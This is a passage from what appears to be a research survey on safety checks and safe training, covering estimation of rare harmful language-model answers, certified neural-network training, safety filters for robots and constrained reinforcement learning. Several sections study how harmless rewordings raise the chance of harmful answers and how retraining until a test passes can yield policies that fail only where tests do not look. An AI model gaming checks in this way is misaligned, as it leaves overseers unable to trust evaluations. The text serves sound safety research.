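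Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to chat models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. They then made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, relies on another model to judge harm, and has so far covered only single replies.

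Their results also show that an estimate for one wording of a question may be a poor guide to the risk from another. For one question, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at five in a trillion. The most dangerous of 25 innocent rewordings raised the estimate to 1.5 in a thousand.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them more often. For a typical event with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of estimates made from 128 samples of the retrained copy of their smaller model were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events rarer than one in ten million, ordinary sampling took on average over 800 times as much computation as their method, including the retraining. But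 most of these events were the appearance of a particular word, which they chose because they could calculate its true probability. The gains were much smaller for events that needed three words in any order, and nobody has a true probability against which to check an estimate for something like the loss of a database.

Like margin objectives, their method needs a measure of how close the model is to failure. A yes-or-no test for "the agent deleted important data" gives the search no direction until a deletion happens, so they add a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. If the event is the model writing a particular word, the score is the model's probability of writing that word next. For lost data, somebody would have to devise a score, which is much the same problem as writing a margin function. Developers who hoped to avoid that problem by testing after training may therefore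 still face it when they check for very rare failures.

If the altered model never produces one kind of failure, these methods can leave it out of the estimate, and the samples may give no sign that anything is missing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem, estimating the chance that a randomly drawn input makes a small model output a particular word. Importance sampling did better there than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest words, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, while the best of the older extrapolation methods tends to overestimate. Their ranking of the two methods depends on how serious an underestimate is. For a catastrophe,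 a method that overestimates the risk is usually safer.

Another approach is to extrapolate from many inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then project how the highest probability rises with the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, so their method would forecast about $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across their misuse tests, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and all of them relied on the assumption that queries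 in use resemble those in the test, which fails when an attacker adapts to the model.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophe without searching for failures, by passing an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer. If a catastrophe required 20 independent features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, the estimate would be $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to confirm by sampling. In the Center's early experiments, this method did no better than importance sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the Center has since beaten ordinary sampling on networks with random weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. Trained networks are harder. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, the Center writes that merely matching sampling on most of the larger models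 would be "a major research breakthrough", and one of those larger models has only 432 parameters.

### The case for a separate check

Despite these limits, checks have advantages over margin objectives. One is that they work on any system the developer can run, regardless of how it was trained, so a company can test a model it bought as well as one it built.

A check can also catch mistakes in the training objective. Suppose the designer's map places the drop two cells further away than it really is. A walker trained to stay three cells from the drop will walk one cell from the real edge, and every number in the training log will look right. Counting real falls will reveal the mistake, but testing in a simulator built from the same map won't. The check therefore has to use independent assumptions as well as an independent tester.

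Finally, a check gives outsiders a chance to stop a release, which a margin objective does not. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a fixed period, for example 0.1%, with lower limits for worse outcomes. They worry that a developer will leave important dangers out of its argument and that evaluators won't notice, so they propose that outside experts write a competing "risk case", an idea they trace to the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. They also want auditors to keep monitoring the system and withdraw its certification if the evidence changes.

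### Retraining until it passes

The main objection is still that a check cannot make a policy safe. Most developers who reject a policy will retrain and test again, which changes what a pass means.

Suppose every training run produces the edge policy, and the developer gives each new version a fresh 20-walk test. Each version has a 20% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 89%. The developer then releases the version that passed, even though it falls as often as the others. This version of the problem is easy to fix if the developer counts the attempts. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% across 100 attempts, the developer replaces the 3 in $3/n$ with about 7.6, so each test needs roughly two and a half times as many trials.

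Making a test longer doesn't help with failures it can't detect. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe policy, an 85% chance of producing one the test rejects, and a 5% chance of producing one that fails only in situations the test leaves out. A developer who gives up after one rejection releases an unsafe policy 5% of the time, while one who retrains until a policy passes does so a third of the time.

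A guarantee may also not hold when test data are reused. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate from data which states a system can probably stay safe in. Their guarantee holds for a set of states fixed in advance. They warn that if the same data also guide the search for the set, the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over and the result needs separate certification. Similarly, a developer who uses failed test cases to improve the next version needs new cases to judge it.

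An exact proof that a network satisfies a property for every input is valid no matter how many earlier networks failed the check. But retraining can still favour networks that satisfy the property as written while causing harm the property doesn't rule out.

Once test results guide training, a policy can improve its score by becoming safer or by failing only in cases the test doesn't cover. Wu and Hilton discuss deliberately training a model to minimize its estimated probability of bad behaviour. They describe this as a generalization of adversarial training, since the estimate can fall even when nobody has found an input that triggers the behaviour. Training on the estimate makes it a margin objective, with distance from catastrophe measured in probability, and the developer then needs different evidence for the final check.

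## Experiments on networks trained to be verifiable

How developers train a network largely decides whether a verifier can prove anything about it. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer network in several ways and ran the same verifier on each version. Here the failure set is a wrong label, and the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The verifier must prove that the margin stays positive however an attacker alters the image within a set limit. These results are for CIFAR-10, a standard test of small colour photographs, where each colour value may shift by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255:

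| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not given | not given |
| Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| Certified, interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| Certified, mixed with adversarial | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

In these experiments, the opponent in adversarial training alters the images. Certified training calculates an upper bound on the harm that any permitted alteration could do, and trains the network to lower that bound.

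The "about 0" figure comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could prove within 1,000 seconds. With ten failures out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%, still far below 64%. The adversarially trained network withstood attack on more images than either certified network, so it isn't necessarily fragile, but nobody knows how many of those images a stronger attack would break. Ordinary training is the weakest of the three under attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary network trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs. With shifts of a single step, it got every test image wrong.

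### Turning a loose bound into a training loss

The layer-by-layer ranges that give a verifier its fast but loose bounds can also guide training. The calculation is called interval bound propagation, or IBP, and Gowal and colleagues made it a practical training method. A small network, adapted from an example in Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, shows how it works. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, there are two hidden units, and $m$ is the margin:

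$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2 + wx), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2 - wx), \qquad m = h_1 + h_2 - 3.5$$

IBP describes each range by its midpoint $\mu$ and radius $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ changes them to

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

Let $w = 1$. The input has midpoint 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first hidden unit then has midpoint 2.5 and radius 0.5, so it lies between 2 and 3. The second has midpoint 1.5 and radius 0.5, so it lies between 1 and 2. Both ranges are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing. Adding the units gives midpoint 4 and radius 1. Subtracting 3.5 puts the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, so IBP can't rule out a wrong label.

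The true margin is 0.5 for every input, because $wx$ cancels when the units are added. IBP's lower bound is smaller because IBP adds the radii, as if both units could reach their minimums at the same time.

Now let $w = 0.4$. One hidden unit lies between 2 and 2.4 and the other between 1.6 and 2, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The network still gives the same output for every input. Both versions therefore have the same ordinary training loss, but IBP can verify only the second.

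To train for this, Gowal and colleagues give the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. They feed these worst-case scores $\hat z$ into the usual classification loss $\ell$, alongside the ordinary scores $z$:

$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two losses. With two labels, the loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. In the example the worst-case margin is $0.5 - w$. Lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.4 reduces the second loss from 0.97 to 0.64 and leaves the first at 0.47, so training lowers $w$.

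Gowal and colleagues start with $\kappa = 1$ and no permitted alteration, then gradually lower $\kappa$ to one half and widen the alterations. They found the gradual widening necessary. The method is fast, taking 3.5 seconds for each pass through the training data on a small digit classifier, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training. Training this way also makes the loose bound nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to 8 steps, IBP alone could not prove that the network classified 68.4% of images correctly, and an exact solver that needs far more compute still failed on 68.0%. IBP can never make the network look safer than it is, whereas an adversarial search can.

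### Fewer cases for the verifier to search

Xiao and colleagues aimed at the exact verifier's main cost, which is splitting units into active and inactive cases. It must consider splitting a unit only if its calculated range includes both positive and negative values. If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of that range before the maximum with zero, their training adds the penalty

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l)$$

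for each unit. The product $ul$ is negative when the range straddles zero, so the penalty pushes units to stay on or stay off.

They started with an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. With an hour for each image, the verifier could prove the network robust on only 19 of 100 images. When they also pushed small weights to zero during training, the verifier succeeded on 89% of images with a limit of two minutes each, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. Adding the stability penalty made verification on digits another 4 to 13 times faster, depending on the size of the alterations, and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it made verification 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

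On the hardest CIFAR-10 task, the penalty raised the share of images proved correct from 7.1% to 20.3%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. A developer who compared only the proved scores would have missed that the network had become easier to fool.

### The price of a proof

How much accuracy networks lose on unaltered images depends on the task. For handwritten digits with small alterations, Mao and colleagues' certified networks classified about 99.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and the verifier proved more than 98% of images correct. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 8 steps in pixel values, their mixed method classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved 35% correct.

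Newer methods sacrifice somewhat less accuracy to make networks verifiable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. A student with the same architecture learns to match the teacher's label probabilities on altered images, while an IBP term keeps the student's bounds tight. With shifts of up to 2 steps, the student's accuracy was 9.5 points lower than the teacher's on ordinary images and 4 points lower under attack, but the proved share rose from about zero to 65%.

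Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a network with 83.5% ordinary accuracy that was proved robust on 66.0% of images, compared with the 50% that Gowal and colleagues proved at the same setting in 2018. A wider version reached 85.4% accuracy but was proved robust on only 60.3% of images. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one, so the wider network may still be more robust.

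A tighter bound ought to harm the network's performance less, because it penalizes the network for fewer alterations that can't happen. Tighter methods do prove more about ordinary networks, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with them often gives worse results than training with IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that the losses from tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly and seem to have more local minima, so following the gradient leads to poor networks. Melis and colleagues mention a second reason, that IBP training reshapes the network until interval bounds fit it well, as lowering $w$ did in the example.

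One exception is in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, where a hybrid with tighter bounds beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to 2 steps (57.1% proved versus 56.0%). The hybrid lost with shifts of up to 8 steps (32.6% versus 35.3%).

The most successful recent methods move away from training on guaranteed bounds. The mixed method in the first table trains on a weighted average of the IBP loss and the adversarial loss. This average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check it after training. Plain IBP could supply a proof from the bounds it trains on, but at this setting it proves 56% of images robust, compared with 64% for the mixed method with a verifier.

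### Controllers trained with their own certificates

Each of these image proofs covers a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph. A controller needs a proof for a whole region of states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function $V$. This function acts like a measure of energy, zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The verifier must prove that every step from a state $s$ with $V(s) < \rho$ leads to a state $s'$ that is still inside a chosen box and satisfies

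$$V(s') \le (1-c)\,V(s)$$

for a fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. The system then settles at the target from anywhere in the region where $V < \rho$. This asks for more than a barrier function does, since a barrier only has to keep the system out of the failure set.

Earlier methods searched for states that break the condition and trained on those. Shi and colleagues divide the box into small cells and train on a certified bound for each. When the bound fails on a cell, they split that cell in two. For a simulated drone, the number of cells grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. The verifier then starts from these cells instead of dividing the box again.

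| System | State variables | Verification, older method | Verification, certified training | Growth in certified region | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Drone, state known | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16 times | 1.0% |
| Drone, state estimated | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times | 0.1% |

Certified training produced larger regions and faster proofs in all three cases. In the third, the speed depended on reusing the cells. Without them, the verifier timed out after 12 hours, although it had a much larger region to cover than with the older method.

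The last column, calculated from the published volumes, shows how quickly coverage shrinks as variables are added. Part of the decline is geometric, because even the largest ball that fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it. The number of cells to check also grows exponentially, as it does for grid solvers. Halving the range of each of 100 variables would create about $10^{30}$ cells. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they treat only low-dimensional systems and that verification may be impossible when there are too many dimensions. They also assume the equations of motion are known.

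Work on related certificates has the same restrictions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a barrier function on whole sets of states, with a loss designed so that the barrier is valid once training converges. This removes the need for a separate verification step, but the networks have at most about ten hidden neurons. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains controllers and Lyapunov functions together and expands the certified region in stages, again for systems with known equations. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of learned safety certificates for nine control tasks, none with more than six state variables.

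### How large a network can be

The largest networks with proofs of this kind have 1 to 2 billion parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers of this size whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs. In a two-label classifier built this way, a positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. If an image scores 0.8, no alteration with a total length below 0.8 can change its label. The proof follows from the score, without a search. But Hu and colleagues had to design the whole network so that distances never increase. They left out attention, the central mechanism in most language models, because its effect on distances is hard to control.

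The largest network in the 2026 competition for verifiers that work on more conventional designs had 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool proved the harder properties. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, which use attention, had networks of at most 76,000 parameters because its designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers.

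The competition also included a language benchmark, which shows what a proof can currently cover. Its designers took sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contains all versions of each sentence. The verifier must prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives the intended label everywhere in that box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

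## Experiments on simulated and physical robots

Shi and colleagues' proofs for trained controllers covered systems with at most eight state variables. A humanoid robot has far more, so researchers test whether training made it safe by running it and counting the failures. Several recent experiments compare policies trained with a filter, a margin in the reward, both, or neither, and then test what happens when the filter is removed.

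### What a policy learns from a filter

In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues train with both a barrier filter and a reward term that penalizes the actions the filter has to correct. Their main test is a simulated robot that must cross a square room to a goal without touching a wall or an obstacle. The start, the goal and the obstacles change each time, and the barrier function is the distance to the nearest thing the robot could hit. They trained four policies and ran them in more than 1,000 random rooms:

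| Added to training | Success without a filter in use | Success with a filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward term and filter | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Reward term only | 91.9% | not tested |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Neither | 51.4% | not tested |

The reward term accounts for nearly all of the safety that the policy keeps when the filter is off. Adding the filter during training raised success by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. The filter's contribution was clearer when random disturbances, with a standard deviation of a fifth of top speed, pushed the robot. With no filter in use, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

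Even the best policy had learned the constraint only partly. Without a filter it failed in 7.3% of rooms, and with one in 1%.

The policy trained with only a filter did worse on its own than the policy trained with neither. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes how a policy can come to depend on a filter. If the policy proposes driving straight at a pillar and the filter steers the robot around it, the robot still gets closer to the goal and the reward goes up, so training makes the policy more likely to propose the same thing next time.

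Bista recommends recording the corrected action instead, which would avoid this problem but doesn't suit every algorithm. Both experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that algorithms of this kind must record the proposed action. As a remedy, they examine subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction.

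### Adding the filter afterwards

The table from Yang and colleagues does not include ordinary training followed by a filter, the combination a developer is most likely to try first. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this combination on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt, and the maximum score was 250. Their filter predicts 20 steps ahead and changes a command only as much as needed to keep a safe continuation available.

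| Training | Score without filter | Score with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 222.1 | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, small penalty for violations | 222.2 | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| With filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 31.2 | 214.1 | 0.22% |
| With filter, penalty ten times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, none of the policies broke a limit in testing, however they had been trained. But adding the filter lowered the ordinary policy's score by a tenth. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the figure-eight extends slightly beyond the position limits and a drone that follows it exactly breaks them. The rest arose because the policy kept steering towards a limit and the filter kept correcting it, which made the drone fly jerkily. Training with the filter and the moderate penalty cut the measure of jerkiness by more than half.

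A developer can get most of this benefit without a filter during training by adding a small penalty for violations. The penalty brought ordinary training to within 4 points of the best filtered score, a smaller gap than the variation of about 14 points within each method. It also gave most of the benefit on a real Crazyflie drone, which flew each policy five times after training in simulation. Out of a possible 375, ordinary training scored 263.5, ordinary training with the penalty 311.7, and training with the filter 316.1.

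The policy in the last row of the table scores the same with or without its filter, but that is not evidence that the filter has become unnecessary. Every policy in the simulated tests broke limits once Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, although larger penalties made this less frequent.

### When a filter costs nothing

Many researchers assume that a filter used in training must hold the policy back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which intervenes only when it has to:

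$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is certain to keep the system in the safe set} \\ \text{some action that is} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A perfect filter never alters a safe action, so a safe policy behaves the same with the filter as without it. The filter also makes the behaviour of any unsafe policy safe. The best return achievable with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. Because the filter never changes, the learner's problem is an ordinary MDP, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one.

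The comparison is with policies that have zero probability of failure. For the walker beside the drop, a perfect filter blocks every cell on the edge route, so training with the filter ends at the inner route's −10. The walker can't get the edge route's −8.8, but neither can any other walker that never falls. A stricter filter could do real damage if, for example, it required four cells of clearance and so blocked the inner route as well.

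The other assumptions are that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that the environment's rules stay fixed, that rewards are bounded, and that the same filter remains in place during use. The 38.7% that Yang and colleagues measured does not contradict the theorem, because they had removed the filter. The theorem describes the final result of training but not how long training takes. Penalizing corrections helped in the drone experiments, although a perfect filter makes such a penalty unnecessary in the limit.

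Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. They had to learn their filters because exact methods don't scale to a car with more than 40 observations. One filter relied on a learned safety value. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state. It recorded no violations in five training runs on each task. Both filtered methods matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones.

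The zero result depends not only on the learning but also on a simulation accurate enough to trust and a state known to be safe, such as standing still for this car.

### Filters against an opponent

A harder test comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, who had four-legged robots play a touchdown game on a field of about five metres by three. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy behind that filter and kept the filter for the matches. They compared this with policies trained by older methods, with and without the same filter added at the end. These are some of the simulated results, in an even game and in one where one robot attacks and the other defends:

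| Training | Filter in matches | Wins, even game | Safe episodes, even game | Wins, attack and defence | Safe episodes, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | no | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian cost limit | no | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
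| Lagrangian cost limit | yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the even game, adding the filter after training had roughly the same effect on these robots as on the drone. Safety improved by up to 22.4 points, and the robots played about as well as before. In the attack-and-defence game, however, adding the filter to the policy whose training episodes had ended at each violation lowered its win rate by 22 points and did not make it safer. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak play of such policies to their repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which makes the filter intervene constantly.

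Even the robot trained with its filter broke a rule in at least one episode in ten. Wu and colleagues prove a version of the optimality theorem for two-player games, but this version also assumes a perfect filter, and they use a neural network to approximate one. They list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

A real robot also played the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten rounds in each role. The robot trained with its filter scored in seven of its ten attacks and stayed safe in eight. The best of the older methods scored in five and stayed safe in six, but ten rounds are too few to show that the difference is real. Safety scores can be misleading on their own. A policy trained under a cost limit had a perfect safety record as a defender because it wandered across the field without contesting the attacker, and it lost every round.

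### Robots that run without one

Yang and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, with the filter and the reward term, then ran them on the physical robot with no filter and no further training. They removed the filter because a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare, and noisy sensors give a filter a poor estimate of where the robot is.

On flat ground, the robot's depth camera located obstacles, which its software treated as cylinders. When the operator commanded it to walk into one, the robot changed its speed and went around. For stairs, the barrier function was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so training penalized the robot for moving its foot toward the riser too fast. The robot couldn't see the stairs and relied on the sensed positions of its joints, but it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. A policy trained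 without the barrier caught its feet on steps of that height and stumbled. The robot also climbed rough concrete stairs outdoors. These were demonstrations with no count of attempts and failures, so they give no real-world figure to compare with the 92.7%.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) reports failure rates for a simulated racing car that learns by copying an expert driver. The expert left the track or spun in 26% of episodes, and a policy trained by plain copying did so in 15%. Passing the expert's actions through a safety filter before the policy copied them lowered the rate to 6.7%, so showing a network only safe actions wasn't enough to make it safe. The paper's method alternates each copying step with several steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest ones the filter would accept. The resulting policy, driving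 without a filter, left the track or spun in 1% of episodes and lapped as fast as the policy trained by plain copying.

Adding the same safety loss to the copying loss as a weighted penalty worked less well. At the best weight, violations still occurred in 5.8% of episodes. Making the weight a hundred times larger slowed the car and raised the rate to 20.7%.

The data seems to explain this. The algorithm repeatedly let the current policy drive and recorded what the expert would do in the states it reached. A policy that was already somewhat safe reached different states, where the expert's guidance was more useful. When Cao and Borrelli retrained a plain copy from scratch on data collected by one of the safer policies, violations fell to 3.6%. They still recommend a runtime filter as a fallback, and their results support this, since adding a filter to the expert removed every violation and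 increased the lap time by less than 1%.

### Benchmarks for cost limits

All of these methods need a filter, and therefore some way to tell which actions are safe. Constrained MDPs need only an environment that returns a cost signal when something goes wrong. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed them as the standard way to study safe exploration, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) supplied a shared set of simulated tasks. The stated aim was safety during learning as well as after it, as with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

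Cost limits haven't prevented violations, because an agent that learns about danger only through costs has to incur some. Oh and colleagues tested constrained policy optimization, a well-known method that restricts each update to respect the cost limit. On the goal task, it collected more violations than an agent that had no explicit cost limit but whose episodes ended at each crash.

Finished agents do better, but they give up reward for it, and more of it as tasks get harder. *RECREG* (2026) compares four agents on two levels of a Safety Gym task in which a robot must reach goals among hazards:

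| Agent | Return, level 1 | Violation rate, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Violation rate, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 22.2 | 5.6% | 20.6 | 18.8% |
| Lagrangian cost limit | 19.1 | 1.1% | 12.7 | 3.4% |
| Shield, older method | 16.7 | 0.4% | 6.4 | 1.3% |
| Shield, *RECREG* | 17.3 | 0.5% | 7.9 | 2.1% |

On level 1, the Lagrangian agent removed four fifths of the violations and lost a seventh of the return. On level 2, with a similar reduction in violations, it lost well over a third of the return. The shields were safer still, but on level 2 they lost more than 60% of the return and still allowed some violations. These results don't contradict the theorem that a perfect filter doesn't reduce return. The shields were imperfect filters, and the unconstrained agent's return isn't the right comparison because it came with violations.

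The newest large comparison, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), found that none of seven safe-learning methods was best across tasks, and that learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. It tested the methods, which include Sauté and the PID version of the Lagrangian method, on eight simulated tasks at up to three levels of difficulty, with 500 million training steps per run and usually ten runs per method.

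In this benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. In tasks where each collision adds 1 to the cost, a policy could average 24 collisions per episode and still count as safe. This threshold is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a failure set that contains a real catastrophe needs a much lower one.

### A danger signal from pictures

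Another weakness of a collision cost as a training signal is that the agent receives it only when it collides. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to provide earlier warning. They used CLIP, an existing network that scores how well a picture matches a description, to compare rendered frames with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Scores for descriptions of good driving added a bonus to the reward, and scores for descriptions of danger fed into the Lagrangian multiplier to raise the penalty for violations when the scene looked dangerous.

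They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of such episodes changed as follows:

| Setting | Lagrangian only | With picture scores | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

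A fall of 12.2 points in the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, would be a substantial gain, but Tetteh and Fleming give several reasons for caution. When they trained a second set of policies with the same settings, its catastrophe rates differed from the first set's by about 7 to 8 points. The new policies may also have been safer partly because they drove less, since 28.6% of their episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% before. Tetteh and Fleming could not explain the increase in the easy setting, which is based on only three training runs for each method.

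The danger scores contributed almost nothing. Tetteh and Fleming averaged them over whole episodes before passing them to the multiplier, which discarded the timing of any warning. Their effect was tiny compared with that of the ordinary collision costs, and when Tetteh and Fleming replayed the logged training updates without the danger scores, the multiplier barely changed. Any improvement in heavy traffic probably came from the bonus for scenes that looked like good driving.

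They also used a simulated race track to check whether the scores could have warned of collisions. A useful danger score would be higher in the 40 steps before a collision than at other times, but these scores were lower on average. They didn't repeat this check in MetaDrive, where the scores may have been more informative. On the track, a plausible description of danger and a capable image model were not enough to produce a working margin function.

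### What the simulators supplied

The successful margin objectives all had a better source of distance measurements. In the navigation task, the simulator stores the position of every obstacle, so calculating the distance to the nearest one takes a line of arithmetic. In the physical tests, tracking equipment supplied the positions, with a motion-capture system for the drone and base stations at the corners of the field for the four-legged robot and its human opponent.

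Simulators also let robots fail during training without physical damage. In ordinary training, the drone broke its limits on more than four steps in five. Wu and colleagues trained their filter in 2,048 simulated games at once, with an adversary trying to bring the robot down. Oh and colleagues also first trained the filter that prevented every violation in a simulator.

Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, because people are too hard to simulate. The physical drone, humanoid and four-legged robot in these experiments all learned in simulation beforehand. Only one of them faced a person, for twenty rounds of a game whose rules defined failure exactly.

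## Experiments on the answers of language models

In the robot experiments, simulators and tracking equipment measured how close a robot was to a collision. A chat model's answer has no physical position, so researchers need another way to measure how far, for example, a reply about household chemicals is from a recipe for poison gas. Some use a cost score, which a second network, trained on people's judgements of harm, gives each answer. Others measure how much less likely the model has become to give answers already known to be safe. A third group measures where the activations the model computes for each token lie relative to a boundary that a classifier has learned.

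### Limiting a learned cost

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and training then adjusts the model to earn a higher score. With a single score, a very helpful answer can make up for being somewhat harmful. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the two apart. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, describe it, annotators compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. This gives a reward $r$ and a cost $c$ for each prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and training solves

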